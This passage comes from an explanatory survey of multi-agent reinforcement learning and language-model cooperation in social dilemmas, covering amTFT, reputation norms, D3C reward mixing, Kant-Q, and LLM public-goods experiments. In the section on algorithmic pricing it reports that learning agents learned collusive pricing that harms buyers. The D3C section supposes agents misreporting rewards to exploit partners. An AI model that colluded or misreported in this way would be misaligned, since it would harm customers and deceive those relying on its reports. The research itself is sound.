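Morri and colleagues paired their agent with a selfish learner trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that improves a policy in small steps. They chose PPO because it had cooperated least in earlier tests. Two PPO learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma ended up defecting and earned 2 per round between them, out of a possible 6.

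An agent that used only the cooperative policy was easy to exploit. It earned 0.7 per round against a PPO learner, which earned 3.7. Their joint payoff of 4.4 was more than double what two PPO learners earned together, but the cooperator earned less than the 1 it would have received from mutual defection. People also exploit machines that cooperate unconditionally.

Once the agent could switch to defection, the joint payoff rose to 5.99. The ratio of the best possible welfare to the welfare reached fell from 3 with two PPO learners to about 1.4 with the unconditional cooperator and almost exactly 1 with the switching agent.

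The table gives joint payoffs for this game and two others. In the stag hunt, two players who hunt together earn 4 each, but a lone hunter loses 1, so each hunts only if it expects the other to. In this version of the traveller's dilemma, claims range from 2 to 10.

| Game | Best possible | Two PPO learners | PPO and switching agent trained beforehand | PPO and switching agent learning during play |
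|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

The last column matters most for practical use, because the agent had no separate training phase and learned both policies while its partner was also learning. In the traveller's dilemma, the improvement was only modest, and results varied considerably between runs.

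PPO learns from the rewards that follow its actions over many rounds, and those rewards include the punishment for defecting. A selfish no-regret learner, by contrast, defects even against tit-for-tat. If one defection triggers one round of punishment, a PPO learner that always defects alternates between rewards of 4 and 1. It averages 2.5 per round, less than the 3 it would earn by cooperating.

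### When punishment gets in the way

CleanUp-Lite is a two-player version of Cleanup on a 4-by-5 grid. Agents can "zap" each other, which stops the target from acting for five rounds. In this game, switching did no better than plain cooperation.

| Partner of the PPO learner | Joint reward | Dirt removed by the PPO learner |
|---|---|---|
| Another PPO learner | 14 ± 5 | 160 ± 40 |
| Agent that always cooperates | 18 ± 5 | 160 ± 90 |
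| Agent that switches | 16 ± 2 | 189 ± 22 |

These are averages over five runs, and the ranges overlap, so the experiment does not show that switching is worse. Switching could plausibly be worse, though, because the defecting policy punishes mainly by zapping. A zapped partner cannot clean, so the river gets dirtier and both agents find fewer apples. During training, the switching agent tried to zap its partner about 60,000 times and succeeded about 12,000 times, roughly twice as often as the agent that always cooperated.

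In the prisoner's dilemma, the punisher gives up the benefits of cooperation for a few rounds, after which both players can immediately cooperate again. In CleanUp-Lite, dirt builds up during the punishment and remains afterwards. The PPO learner cleaned more when its partner could punish it, but the extra cleaning did not make up for the disruption.

The count of shortfalls may also be misleading in this game, because the best arrangement may be for one agent to clean while the other picks apples. An agent that compares its partner's behaviour with its own cooperative policy could treat that division of labour as defection. Morri and colleagues suggest that future agents should learn when to switch and for how long.

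Their method is also limited to two players, where the agent knows who defected and can punish that player. In a larger group, cleaning less would also hurt the agents that had cooperated. Eccles and colleagues' method worked in groups of five, but their four imitators all matched the same selfish learner, which gave it an unusually strong influence on the group. With several selfish learners, each would gain less by setting a good example.

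### Reciprocity through reputation

In a large population, two agents may never meet again, so they may get no chance to reward or punish each other later. Under indirect reciprocity, an agent treats others according to how they have treated third parties. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) studies this with a donation game. A donor decides whether to give up 1 unit of payoff so that the recipient gains 5. Observers then give the donor a good or bad reputation, which everyone knows.

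A social norm determines which reputation the donor gets. The table shows four common norms.

| Norm | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

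Under image scoring, a donor who refuses to help a defector gets a bad reputation. This weakens the incentive to withhold help from defectors, so defection can spread. Stern judging and simple standing let donors refuse recipients with bad reputations without damaging their own.

Smit and Santos divide the population into a majority of 90 percent and a minority of 10 percent. Agents can take group membership into account, and the norm can judge dealings within a group differently from dealings between groups. The role of group membership matters in practice for platforms with ratings. Smit and Santos cite a field experiment in which Airbnb hosts were less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names.

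If everyone in the majority always defects, the minority cannot sustain cooperation, even among themselves. A rough calculation shows why. An agent acts as donor and recipient equally often, so the reputation from one donation affects about one encounter as recipient before the next judgement replaces it. Only one potential donor in ten belongs to the minority, so a good reputation is worth at most 0.1 · 5 = 0.5, less than the cost of 1. For the majority, the same calculation gives 0.9 · 5 = 4.5, so the majority can sustain cooperation even if the minority defects.

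Biased norms can also produce cooperation that excludes the minority. In one kind of stable outcome, the majority helps only its own members and the minority helps nobody. About 81 percent of encounters are between two members of the majority, so the population looks highly cooperative while the minority receives nothing. This exclusion would not show up in total welfare, so Smit and Santos also report the ratio of the worse-off group's average payoff to the better-off group's.

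Some biased norms still lead to fair treatment because they support strategies that ignore group membership, and both groups then do well. All the norms with the highest levels of cooperation and fairness used stern judging or simple standing within groups, and one of those two between groups.

These results describe what is stable once everyone follows a strategy. Smit and Santos also let 50 Q-learners, 45 in the majority and 5 in the minority, learn from scratch. Even with a benefit ten times the cost, the learners failed to reach the fair and cooperative outcome under some norms that could have supported it. Stern judging came closest to its predicted performance, but with smaller benefits it worked reliably only if some agents started out cooperative. The model also assumes that everyone agrees on every reputation, and cooperation is harder to maintain when agents hold private opinions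 of each other.

### Ordinary Q-learners compared with people

Reciprocity can also emerge without special rewards or policies, since two Q-learners can learn to play win-stay, lose-shift. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) examined how often this happens and compared the results with human play. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection gives each player 25, while a lone defector gets 50 and the exploited cooperator gets 12. They combined three rewards for mutual cooperation (32, 40 and 48) with four probabilities of another round (50, 75, 90 and 95 percent). The human data came from earlier experiments and from new ones with 240 participants.

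With the standard settings, people cooperated more than Q-learners in all twelve combinations, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The algorithms' cooperation rate never exceeded 60 percent, while people's reached 90 percent. The gap was largest with a reward of 40 and a 75 percent chance of another round, where people cooperated about 60 percent of the time and the algorithms 0.35 percent.

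Cooperation was a reasonable choice in that game. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, an earlier version of the study, that a player does better by cooperating until the partner defects than by always defecting, if there is at least a 27 percent chance that the partner will also cooperate until the other player defects. The algorithms still settled on defection. They started with no experience, whereas people have a lifetime of dealing with others and can try to work out a partner's intentions.

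Having the algorithms try many more random actions during training changed how they compared with people in a few cases. They cooperated slightly more than people when the reward was 40 or 48 and the chance of another round was 95 percent. In most of the other games, the extra exploration made them cooperate less.

People and the algorithms also cooperated in different ways. People mostly used tit-for-tat, or cooperated until the first defection and always defected after that. The algorithms used tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift, but also a strategy that cooperates only after both players have defected. Two players with this strategy alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate only half the time.

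When Kasberger and colleagues had the algorithms change partners within larger groups, that strategy disappeared and permanent retaliation became common, but the gap between people and algorithms remained. In the main experiments, each pair of algorithms had trained together for at least 100 million rounds, so even their successes are weak evidence of how they would treat an unfamiliar partner.

### When the cooperating players are sellers

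The welfare measure used so far counts only the players' payoffs, which can be misleading if their cooperation harms somebody else. Suppose two sellers with no costs can each charge 2 or 3. Eight buyers would each pay up to 4 for the product, and two would each pay up to 2.5. Buyers choose the cheaper seller, or split equally between the two if the prices are the same.

| | Both charge 3 | Both charge 2 |
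|---|---|---|
| Sellers' revenue | 24 | 20 |
| Buyers' gain (value minus price) | 8 | 17 |
| Total | 32 | 37 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma for the sellers. Each earns 12 if both charge 3, but if only one cuts its price, it earns 20. If both charge 2, each earns 10. The price of anarchy for the sellers is therefore 24/20 = 1.2. Reciprocity could eliminate their loss by keeping both prices at 3, but the buyers would lose 9 while the sellers together gained only 4.

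Economists call such an arrangement collusion when the threat of punishment keeps prices high. Kasberger and colleagues describe simulations by Calvano and colleagues and by Klein in which Q-learners often learned to charge collusive prices without being told to. When one seller cut its price, average prices fell and then gradually rose again, much as cooperation returns after a period of punishment in amTFT.

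It is uncertain how much this adds to the collusion already found among human sellers. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, ordinary Q-learners usually cooperated less than people. However, Kasberger and colleagues also cite Tobias Werner's finding that pricing algorithms can be more collusive than human sellers in laboratory markets. Other researchers have studied pricing algorithms in real markets, including German petrol stations and Amazon.

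Agents built to reciprocate could collude more reliably than ordinary learners. An amTFT agent learns its cooperative policy by maximising the players' combined reward. In the example, that policy would be to charge 3, and the agent would punish a competitor for charging customers less.

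## D3C: agents that learn how much of each other's reward to count

In D3C, short for decentralised, differentiable, dynamic compromise, each agent starts out selfish and learns to count part of the other agents' rewards alongside its own. This changes what the agent is trying to achieve, whereas a tit-for-tat agent changes how it acts when its partner defects. In *D3C*, Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022) derived the method from the price of anarchy and arrived at a form of win-stay, lose-shift.

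### Why better learning is not enough

Independent learners reach a bad equilibrium because each optimises its own reward. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) concludes that better optimisation cannot help, so a designer must either change the rewards or hand the decision to a central planner.

Gemp and colleagues give an example with two agents that each choose a number between 0 and 1. They try to minimise a loss, which is a reward with the sign reversed. In one version of the game, the first agent's loss is

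f₁ = x₁² + 1/(x₂² + 0.1)

and the second agent's is the same with the numbers exchanged. Each agent lowers its own loss by lowering its own number, but this raises the other's loss. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, and each then loses 10. If both chose 0.95, each would lose only 1.9, so the price of anarchy is about 5.3. Some learning methods anticipate how an agent's moves will affect its partner's learning, but they also end at 0, because lowering one's own number pays whatever the partner does.

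### The mixing matrix

D3C lets agents redistribute their losses. Each row of the table shows how one agent divides its loss, and each column shows what one agent must minimise.

| | Counted by agent 1 | Counted by agent 2 | Counted by agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of agent 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Loss of agent 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Loss of agent 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the original losses are 10, 20 and 40, agent 1 minimises 0.9 · 10 + 0.3 · 20 + 0.5 · 40 = 35. Agents 2 and 3 minimise mixed losses of 15 and 20. Mixing never changes the total loss, which is 70 here, because every row sums to 1. No weight can be negative, so agents cannot learn to count another agent's loss as a gain.

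Each agent controls only its own row, so agent 3 can make agent 1 count agent 3's loss but cannot choose to count agent 1's.

### A price of anarchy for one learning step

The full price of anarchy is impractical to calculate in most games, so Gemp and colleagues consider only the short line between the agents' current strategies and their strategies after the next learning step. The local price of anarchy is the total loss at the worst equilibrium on this line, divided by the lowest total loss on it.

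Suppose both agents in the example have reached 0.5, where each loses 3.11, and the next step would take them to 0.45, where each loses 3.51. The equilibrium on the line is at 0.45, because each agent minimizes its own loss by choosing the lowest number available. The local price of anarchy is therefore 3.51/3.11, or 1.13.

By applying the smoothness condition from routing games to such a step, Gemp and colleagues obtain an upper bound that each agent can estimate for itself:

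ρᵢ = 1 + Δt · max(0, relative rate of change of agent i's loss + gᵢ²/(m · agent i's loss))

Here Δt is the size of the step, gᵢ is how steeply the agent's loss changes with its own strategy, and m is a constant set by the designer. If m is large, the last term almost disappears, and the estimate is 1 plus the proportion by which the agent's loss rises during the step, or exactly 1 if the loss falls. The highest estimate in the group is the bound.

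In the example, the formula without its last term gives 1.12, slightly below the true 1.13. The bound ignores effects that depend on the square of the step size, so it holds only for small steps.

### How the bound leads to win-stay, lose-shift

Each agent adjusts its row to lower its own estimate. While its mixed loss is falling, the estimate is already 1 and the agent keeps its row. When the loss rises, the agent changes its row in the direction that would slow the rise. This is a version of win-stay, lose-shift that responds to whether results are getting better, rather than to whether the last result was good as in the ordinary rule.

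When both agents in the example are at 0.5 and heading towards 0, their losses are rising, so they change their rows. Once each passes more than 11 percent of its loss to the other, both do better by raising their numbers, so their losses fall and they keep the mixture. If they stop at 15 percent, they settle at about 0.57 and lose 2.7 each, which is much better than 10 but worse than the 1.9 they could reach. Under the rule, they go no further because their losses have stopped rising.

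For the same reason, agents already at a bad equilibrium would stay there. Gemp and colleagues can prevent this by adding a constant ε to the rate of change, so an agent keeps its row only if its loss is falling fast enough. They also use the absolute rate of change instead of the relative rate, because the relative rate depends on which payoff counts as zero. An optional penalty pulls each row back towards selfishness, but its weight was at or near zero in the experiments.

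One variant, in which agents tried to slow the rise in their original loss rather than their mixed loss, solved a two-player prisoner's dilemma but not versions with 3, 5 or 10 players. Another, in which agents chose whose losses to take on rather than who should share their own, made little progress.

### The trial-and-error version

If the formulas for the losses are known, an agent can calculate how a new row would affect everyone's next step. In reinforcement learning it has to experiment. It starts with 99 percent of the weight on its own reward, makes a small random change to its row and keeps the change for 5 to 10 training steps. During this trial, all agents announce their rewards, and each learns from its own mixture of them. If the agent's average return has fallen by the end of the trial, it moves its row in the opposite direction to the change. Otherwise it goes back to the row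 it had before the trial.

The settings for Coins and Cleanup weaken this rule considerably. With ε at 100, an agent "stays", leaving its row alone, only if its return rose by at least 100 per training step, which is practically impossible in Coins. It therefore moves away from almost every change it tries, but slightly less far after a good trial than after a bad one. Over many trials, this still favours mixtures that raise returns.

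### Braess's paradox

Braess's paradox, which Dietrich Braess described in 1968, occurs when a new road makes everyone's journey longer. Gemp and colleagues use a network in which four drivers travel from S to E, through either A or B. The drivers' travel times are consistent with the roads from S to A and from B to E each taking 10 minutes times the number of drivers on them, and the roads from A to E and from S to B always taking 45 minutes. Two drivers take each route, so each journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

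Now suppose a new road connects A to B and takes no time. The first driver to go from S through A and B to E needs only 20 + 30 = 50 minutes. The others follow, and when all four take the shortcut, each needs 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Nobody gains by returning to an old route, which would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. The best possible average is still 65, so the price of anarchy is 80/65, or about 1.23. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025) explains that the ratio can reach 4/3 in a Braess network, the maximum for linear delays when each driver has a negligible effect on them.

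The first driver to take the shortcut saves 15 minutes but delays two others by 10 minutes each, so a driver who counts each of the others' minutes as more than three quarters of their own has no incentive to take it. Drivers who count everyone's time equally can also leave the 80-minute equilibrium by switching routes one at a time, which lowers the total travel time from 320 minutes to 295, 270, 265 and finally 260. Such drivers can still get stuck in other networks, such as the three-driver detour described earlier, where no single switch lowers the total.

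Over 1,000 runs, selfish learners settled on the 80-minute commute, while D3C brought the average ratio close to 1. D3C drivers also had shorter average commutes than selfish drivers in 1,000 randomly generated networks with the same paradox.

### Results in social dilemmas

In the ten-player prisoner's dilemma, each player sets a level of cooperation towards each of the other nine. A player loses 1 for every player that fully defects against it, and it also prefers the others to defect against one another. Each player loses 9 under total defection and 8.1 at the best outcome, so the price of anarchy is 10/9. D3C lowered it to 1, but this was an easy test because only a tenth of the loss was avoidable. Gemp and colleagues also report a version with a price of anarchy of 10, obtained by shrinking a constant in the losses, but their formula squares the losses, so the constant cancels and the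 price of anarchy is still 10/9.

They also prove that D3C agents do better than selfish ones in a mixed group playing this game. With five of each, their formulas give a loss of 8.2 for a D3C agent and 9.8 for a selfish one. The proof requires that players can cooperate with some partners and defect against others, so it does not apply to Cleanup, where a clean river also benefits agents that never clean.

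In Coins, an agent that takes its partner's coin gains 1 and the partner loses 2, so an agent should stop taking the partner's coins once it gives the partner's reward more than a third of the total weight. Over ten training runs, D3C agents came close to the return of agents trained on total reward. But in one run they learned to cooperate, went back to taking each other's coins for a while, and then cooperated again. Both agents gave their own reward more weight during the lapse, and similar swings appeared under various settings.

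Gemp and colleagues interpret this as reciprocity, because the two agents' weights moved together more than chance would explain (p = 0.018). The correlations were modest, between 0.19 and 0.34. But the rule doesn't make an agent respond to its partner's weights, and two agents reacting separately to the same drop in reward could produce the same pattern.

In Cleanup, D3C raised both total and individual rewards above those of selfish learners. When Gemp and colleagues trained five agents on total reward, three always ate apples and two only cleaned. The D3C agents took turns, and all five earned something. Without an explicit preference for equality, they reached a fairer division than the benevolent agents of Mohamed and colleagues. In HarvestPatch, the version of Harvest with separate patches, D3C also improved on selfish learning, but slowly.

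### What D3C does not guarantee

According to Gemp and colleagues' summary of the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, no mechanism can guarantee the best total welfare, a balanced budget, voluntary participation and an equilibrium all at once. D3C guarantees only the balanced budget, because the rows sum to 1.

Because the bound covers only the next step, agents can settle on an outcome that is better than nearby ones but not the best available. Gemp and colleagues show this for two agents that already count both losses equally. From random starting points, the agents end up with a total loss of −0.75 in three cases out of seven, although −1 is possible.

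Joining can also leave an agent worse off. In another two-player game, the losses are x₁² and x₂² − 1.1x₁². Both losses are 0 at the selfish equilibrium, but with D3C the first agent loses 1.08 while the second gains 1.16. Gemp and colleagues use the game to show that D3C is less harsh than minimising the total loss, which would increase the first agent's loss without limit. Agents also cannot refuse a share of another agent's loss, and Gemp and colleagues acknowledge that a real market would need a stage at which they could.

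The method also assumes that agents announce their true rewards, which nobody outside a simulation can easily check. Suppose two agents in Coins each give the other's reward a tenth of the weight. Taking the partner's coin is worth 0.9 · 1 − 0.1 · 2 = 0.7, so both keep doing it. If one agent reports a loss of 20 instead of 2, taking its coin is worth 0.9 · 1 − 0.1 · 20 = −1.1 to its partner, so the partner stops while the misreporting agent can keep taking coins. Gemp and colleagues did not test agents that misreport.

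The results in Coins and Cleanup may also make D3C look somewhat better than it is, because Gemp and colleagues chose D3C's extra settings in five separate validation runs but left the underlying learning algorithm at its default settings for all agents.

### Gifts, fixed shares and outside help

Andrei Lupu and Doina Precup introduced another way to share rewards, called gifting, in which an agent can choose to send reward to another during play. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) describes two versions. In one, the giver loses as much as it gives. In the other, each agent has a fixed gift budget per episode, so giving doesn't reduce its own reward.

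In a method called Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), an agent uses a neural network to decide how much reward to give the others after seeing what they have done. The agent trains this network to increase its own reward by influencing how the others learn. According to Gemp and colleagues, every agent needs access to the others' policies, and the gifts are extra reward with no stated source. Both LIO and D3C came close to the best result in a simplified Cleanup, but so did the selfish learners that Gemp and colleagues trained, so the comparison is not very informative.

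Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measured how much reward agents need to share. Each agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. They first trained agents to be selfish, then lowered s in stages until total reward stopped improving significantly. With seven agents, the largest s that worked was between 0.29 and 0.33 in Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Cleanup. An agent must therefore count each other agent's reward about 40 to 50 percent as much as its own. In Harvest, total reward rose from 295 at s = 0.33 to 540 at s = 0.29.

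Sharing all reward equally (s = 1/7) was unnecessary and did slightly worse. In one Cleanup group, an agent became a full-time cleaner and got its reward from its share of the others' apples.

When some agents affect each other more than others do, sharing equally with everyone can make agents give away more of their rewards than necessary. In a three-player example from *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), players can keep only 3/5 of their rewards if they share equally, but 3/4 if each can choose how much to give to whom. D3C's matrix allows unequal sharing of this kind. In a simulated election with two candidates in each of two parties, candidates at first hurt their own party by attacking each other. After D3C training, each candidate placed about 92 percent of its weight within its party, and the parties continued to compete.

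Planners don't have to rely on reported rewards. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) describes a planner that infers agents' preferences from their behaviour and adjusts their incentives. Its average shortfall relative to a planner that knew the preferences shrinks towards zero. Carissimo and colleagues leave rewards unchanged and use a recommender to control the signals that Q-learners receive in a Braess network. Well-chosen signals steered even large groups to the best outcome, but the recommender must be able to model how the learners decide.

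### Kant-Q: what if everyone did the same?

The economist John Roemer calls an outcome a Kantian equilibrium if everyone takes the action that each would most like everyone to take. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player compares the payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation with the payoff of 1 for mutual defection. The players ignore the payoffs of 5 and 0, which arise only when one cooperates and the other defects.

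*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) turns this idea into a learning rule. Each agent keeps an ordinary Q-learning table. After every step it sees its own reward, the next state and a single bit, which is 1 if all agents took the same action and 0 otherwise. The agent applies the usual Q-learning update only if the bit is 1.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.9, cooperation is then worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Defecting once and then cooperating is worth 1 + 0.9 · 30 = 28. The agents learned to cooperate in all five runs, while ordinary Q-learners learned to defect. Kant-Q therefore reduced the ratio of best possible to actual welfare from 3 to 1.

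The guarantee applies to symmetric games, in which swapping the players' actions swaps their payoffs in the same way. On the steps that count, every agent faces the same problem as a single learner choosing for the whole group. Standard results therefore show that all the tables converge to the same values, as long as every common action keeps occurring. The best actions in the final table form a Kantian equilibrium. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, no other combination of definite choices can make one player better off than this equilibrium does without making another worse off.

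This condition matters in large groups. Bharadwaj and colleagues simulated a lake fishery in which each agent chooses one of eight catch sizes every month. The lake holds up to 20 tons of fish per agent, and the stock left after each harvest doubles, up to that limit. Each agent can sustainably catch 10 tons a month, or 120 tons a year. The table shows the average catch per agent and an equality score, which is 1 when all catches are the same.

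| Learners | Catch, 5 agents | Equality, 5 agents | Catch, 200 agents | Equality, 200 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kant-Q, shared random choices | 120 | 1.00 | 120 | 1.00 |
| Kant-Q, separate random choices | 50 | 0.95 | 20 | 0.61 |
| Selfish Q-learners | 20 | 0.90 | 20 | 0.87 |
| Q-learners paid the group average (10 percent random choices) | 113 | 0.70 | 20 | 0.74 |

When five agents explored separately, they all tried an action that none of them currently preferred at the same time only about once in a million visits to a state, so they hardly learned. The successful agents exchanged no messages during training, but they used the same random seed, so they always tried the same action together. In effect, one learner's experience was copied to the whole group, which is why the group's size made no difference.

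Assuming symmetry excludes many of the cases that other methods were built for. In Cleanup, for example, agents stand in different places, so the same movement can take one to the river and another to the orchard. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents (extended abstract)* (2021) expresses doubt that any general and practical definition of Kantian equilibrium exists. It also cites Jon Elster's objection that Kantian reasoning resembles magical thinking, because people act as though their own choice could determine others' choices. The objection is weaker for copies of one program, which may make the same choice for the same reason.

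A trained Kant-Q agent can be exploited by a partner that follows a different rule. If the partner always defects, the agent doesn't update on the steps where it cooperates and earns 0, because the two actions don't match. When it defects too, it updates the value of defection to 1 + 0.9 · 30 = 28, which is still below the 30 in its table for cooperation, so it continues to cooperate. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest having the agent test whether the other agents are Kantian and switch to the best selfish response if they are not.

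## Language models in social dilemmas with each other

The agents in the earlier sections had no social preferences until a designer supplied them or a learning rule produced them. Developers of large language models, by contrast, train them to predict the next word in a huge body of human writing, including stories about fairness, complaints about free-riders and textbooks on game theory. A language model may therefore share money or answer defection with defection even though nobody programmed it to.

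### Separating preferences from mistakes

A player who contributes little to a public good may be selfish, may fail to see that a contribution now will bring a larger return later, or may have made a slip. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate all of these at once. They assume that a model values an outcome by

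U = m · [(1 − a) · X + a · Y] − q · |X − Y| + v · E

Here X is the model's own total earnings, Y is the partner's, and E is an environmental effect that adds to nobody's earnings. The number a, between 0 and 1, measures altruism. A positive q represents an aversion to a gap in earnings, and a negative q represents a preference for one. The weights m and v and the absolute value of q sum to 1. Because the gap counts equally whoever is ahead and altruism cannot be negative, the formula cannot represent the people Fehr and Schmidt described, who dislike being behind more than being ahead.

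Five more numbers describe how the model turns these values into choices: the weight it gives to future rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, how consistently it picks the better action, how strongly it tends to repeat its last action, and how often it chooses at random. The method tries many combinations of preferences and decision errors and favours those that make the observed choices most probable.

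Someone who ignores planning can mistake selfish contributions for altruism. Suppose each contributed token returns 0.6 to the giver and 0.8 to the partner. In the last round, giving a token costs the model 0.4 and brings the partner 0.8, so a model that cares only about the money the two players receive gives if a is above 1/3. In earlier rounds, the partner may copy the model's previous contribution. Each token given then brings one back in the next round, which is worth 0.8 to the model, so even a completely selfish model contributes if it values the next round at more than half of the present one.

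Abels and colleagues tested three open models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played three games against a scripted partner whose rule was given in the prompt. The first was a public goods game. The second was the collective-risk dilemma, in which players may lose part of what they kept if their joint contributions fall below a threshold. In the third, players draw on a shared stock that can collapse. Each game had 500 scenarios, which varied in payoffs, partner and length, from one to five rounds. The models also took fifteen choice tests, most adapted from tests economists and psychologists use with people, such as dividing money with a passive recipient or giving some to an environmental cause.

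The table shows the estimates for models without instructions about what to value.

| Weight | Choice tests | Public goods | Collective risk | Shared stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism (a) | About 0.5 for all three | Near 0 for all three | Near 0 for all three | Near 0 for all three |
| Inequality (q) | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Environment (v) | High for all three | Near 0 for Muse and Qwen, somewhat higher for Gemma | Higher than with the shared stock, for all three | Near 0 for all three |

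In the example above, a model with a = 0.5 would give every token in the last round, and one with a = 0 would give none. In the public goods game, Muse and Qwen kept much more for themselves than their answers in the choice tests predicted, and Gemma did so to a lesser degree. The models were generous when a question tested only generosity, but nearly selfish when generosity competed with other aims. This difference persisted in final rounds, where there is nothing left to plan for, so poor planning cannot explain it.

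Instructions changed the estimates considerably. The average estimate of *a* in the games was 0.05 when the prompt described a purely self-interested character and 0.93 when it described a purely other-regarding one. Across all the weights, the correlation between intended and estimated values was 0.92 for Gemma, 0.91 for Qwen and 0.85 for Muse. The estimates matched the prompt less reliably when the character cared only about the environment. The estimate of *v* was then 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma but 0.42 with the shared stock.

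These estimates depend on the assumed formula, and Abels and colleagues acknowledge that different mixtures of preferences and errors can explain the same choices. The partners may also have encouraged selfishness, since a player who knows a partner's rule in advance has less reason to treat that partner as somebody who deserves fairness.

### Do models that reason longer contribute less?

Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, which improves their results in mathematics and programming. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared them with ordinary language models in a public goods game. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds without talking to each other. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and joined one of two groups. Contributions within a group were multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally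 among its members. In one of the groups, members could also spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment removed 3.

If everyone contributes everything, each agent earns 52 tokens per round, including 20 set aside for rewards and punishments. If no one contributes, each earns 40. The last column shows 52 divided by the average payoff, so selfish play without punishment would score 1.3.

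| Model | Mean contribution | Decisions to give 5 tokens or fewer | Average payoff | 52 ÷ payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 | 1.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 | 1.14 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 | 1.08 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 | 1.41 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 | 1.25 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 | 1.19 |
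| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 | 1.20 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 | 1.31 |

Five reasoning set-ups contributed less than any of the four ordinary models. People in the experiment on which the game is based contributed 18.3 tokens, more than every model except Llama. They also punished more often than they rewarded, while most of the ordinary models almost never punished.

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini contributed more, which does not fit a simple link between reasoning and selfishness. It also earned less, and at high effort its average payoff was below the 40 tokens that agents would earn by contributing nothing. Punishment probably explains much of the drop in earnings, because the ratio of punishments to rewards rose from 0.22 at low effort to 0.88 at high effort.

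In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models play several single-round games. In the public goods game, four players each choose whether to contribute, and the total doubles before the players share it. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated, with the reasoning version listed after the standard one.

| Models | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
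|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every family, but the size of the drop varied enormously. Most of these pairs are separate models, which may differ in more than their reasoning. The Claude comparison avoids this problem because it compares the same model with and without extended thinking, and it found only a small drop. Another comparison within one model found a much larger drop. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o work through 15 steps before deciding, its cooperation rate in the public goods game fell from 96 to 33 percent.

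Reasoning had no consistent effect on punishment. In a game where a bystander can pay to punish someone who treated another person unfairly, GPT-4o punished in 98 of 100 trials, o1 in 59 and DeepSeek-R1 in all 100. In the ultimatum game, GPT-4o would accept as little as 10 percent of the sum on average, o1 about 7 percent and DeepSeek-R1 about 22 percent. GPT-4o and o1 were therefore much easier to exploit than students, who often reject larger offers.

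Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In groups with two of each, the cooperation rate began at about 58 percent and fell below 50, because GPT-4o's cooperation fell by more than o1's somewhat increased. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding. But each additional o1 lowered the group's earnings, so o1 players did worse among themselves than their advantage over GPT-4o would suggest.

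### Other games and newer models

Reasoning models behaved very differently in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (Li, Jia and Zhao, 2025), which placed 225 agents in nine city blocks with room for 50 residents each. A resident's utility is highest when the block is half full, and it falls less when the block is above that level than when it is equally far below. Utility is 0.80 in a block with 20 residents and 0.90 in a block with 30.

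Someone who moves from the first block to the second therefore gains 0.08, even after adding to the crowding there. But the 19 people left behind lose 0.04 each and the 30 in the new block lose 0.02 each, so total utility falls by 1.28. Moving the other way would lower the mover's utility by 0.06 but raise the total by 1.32.

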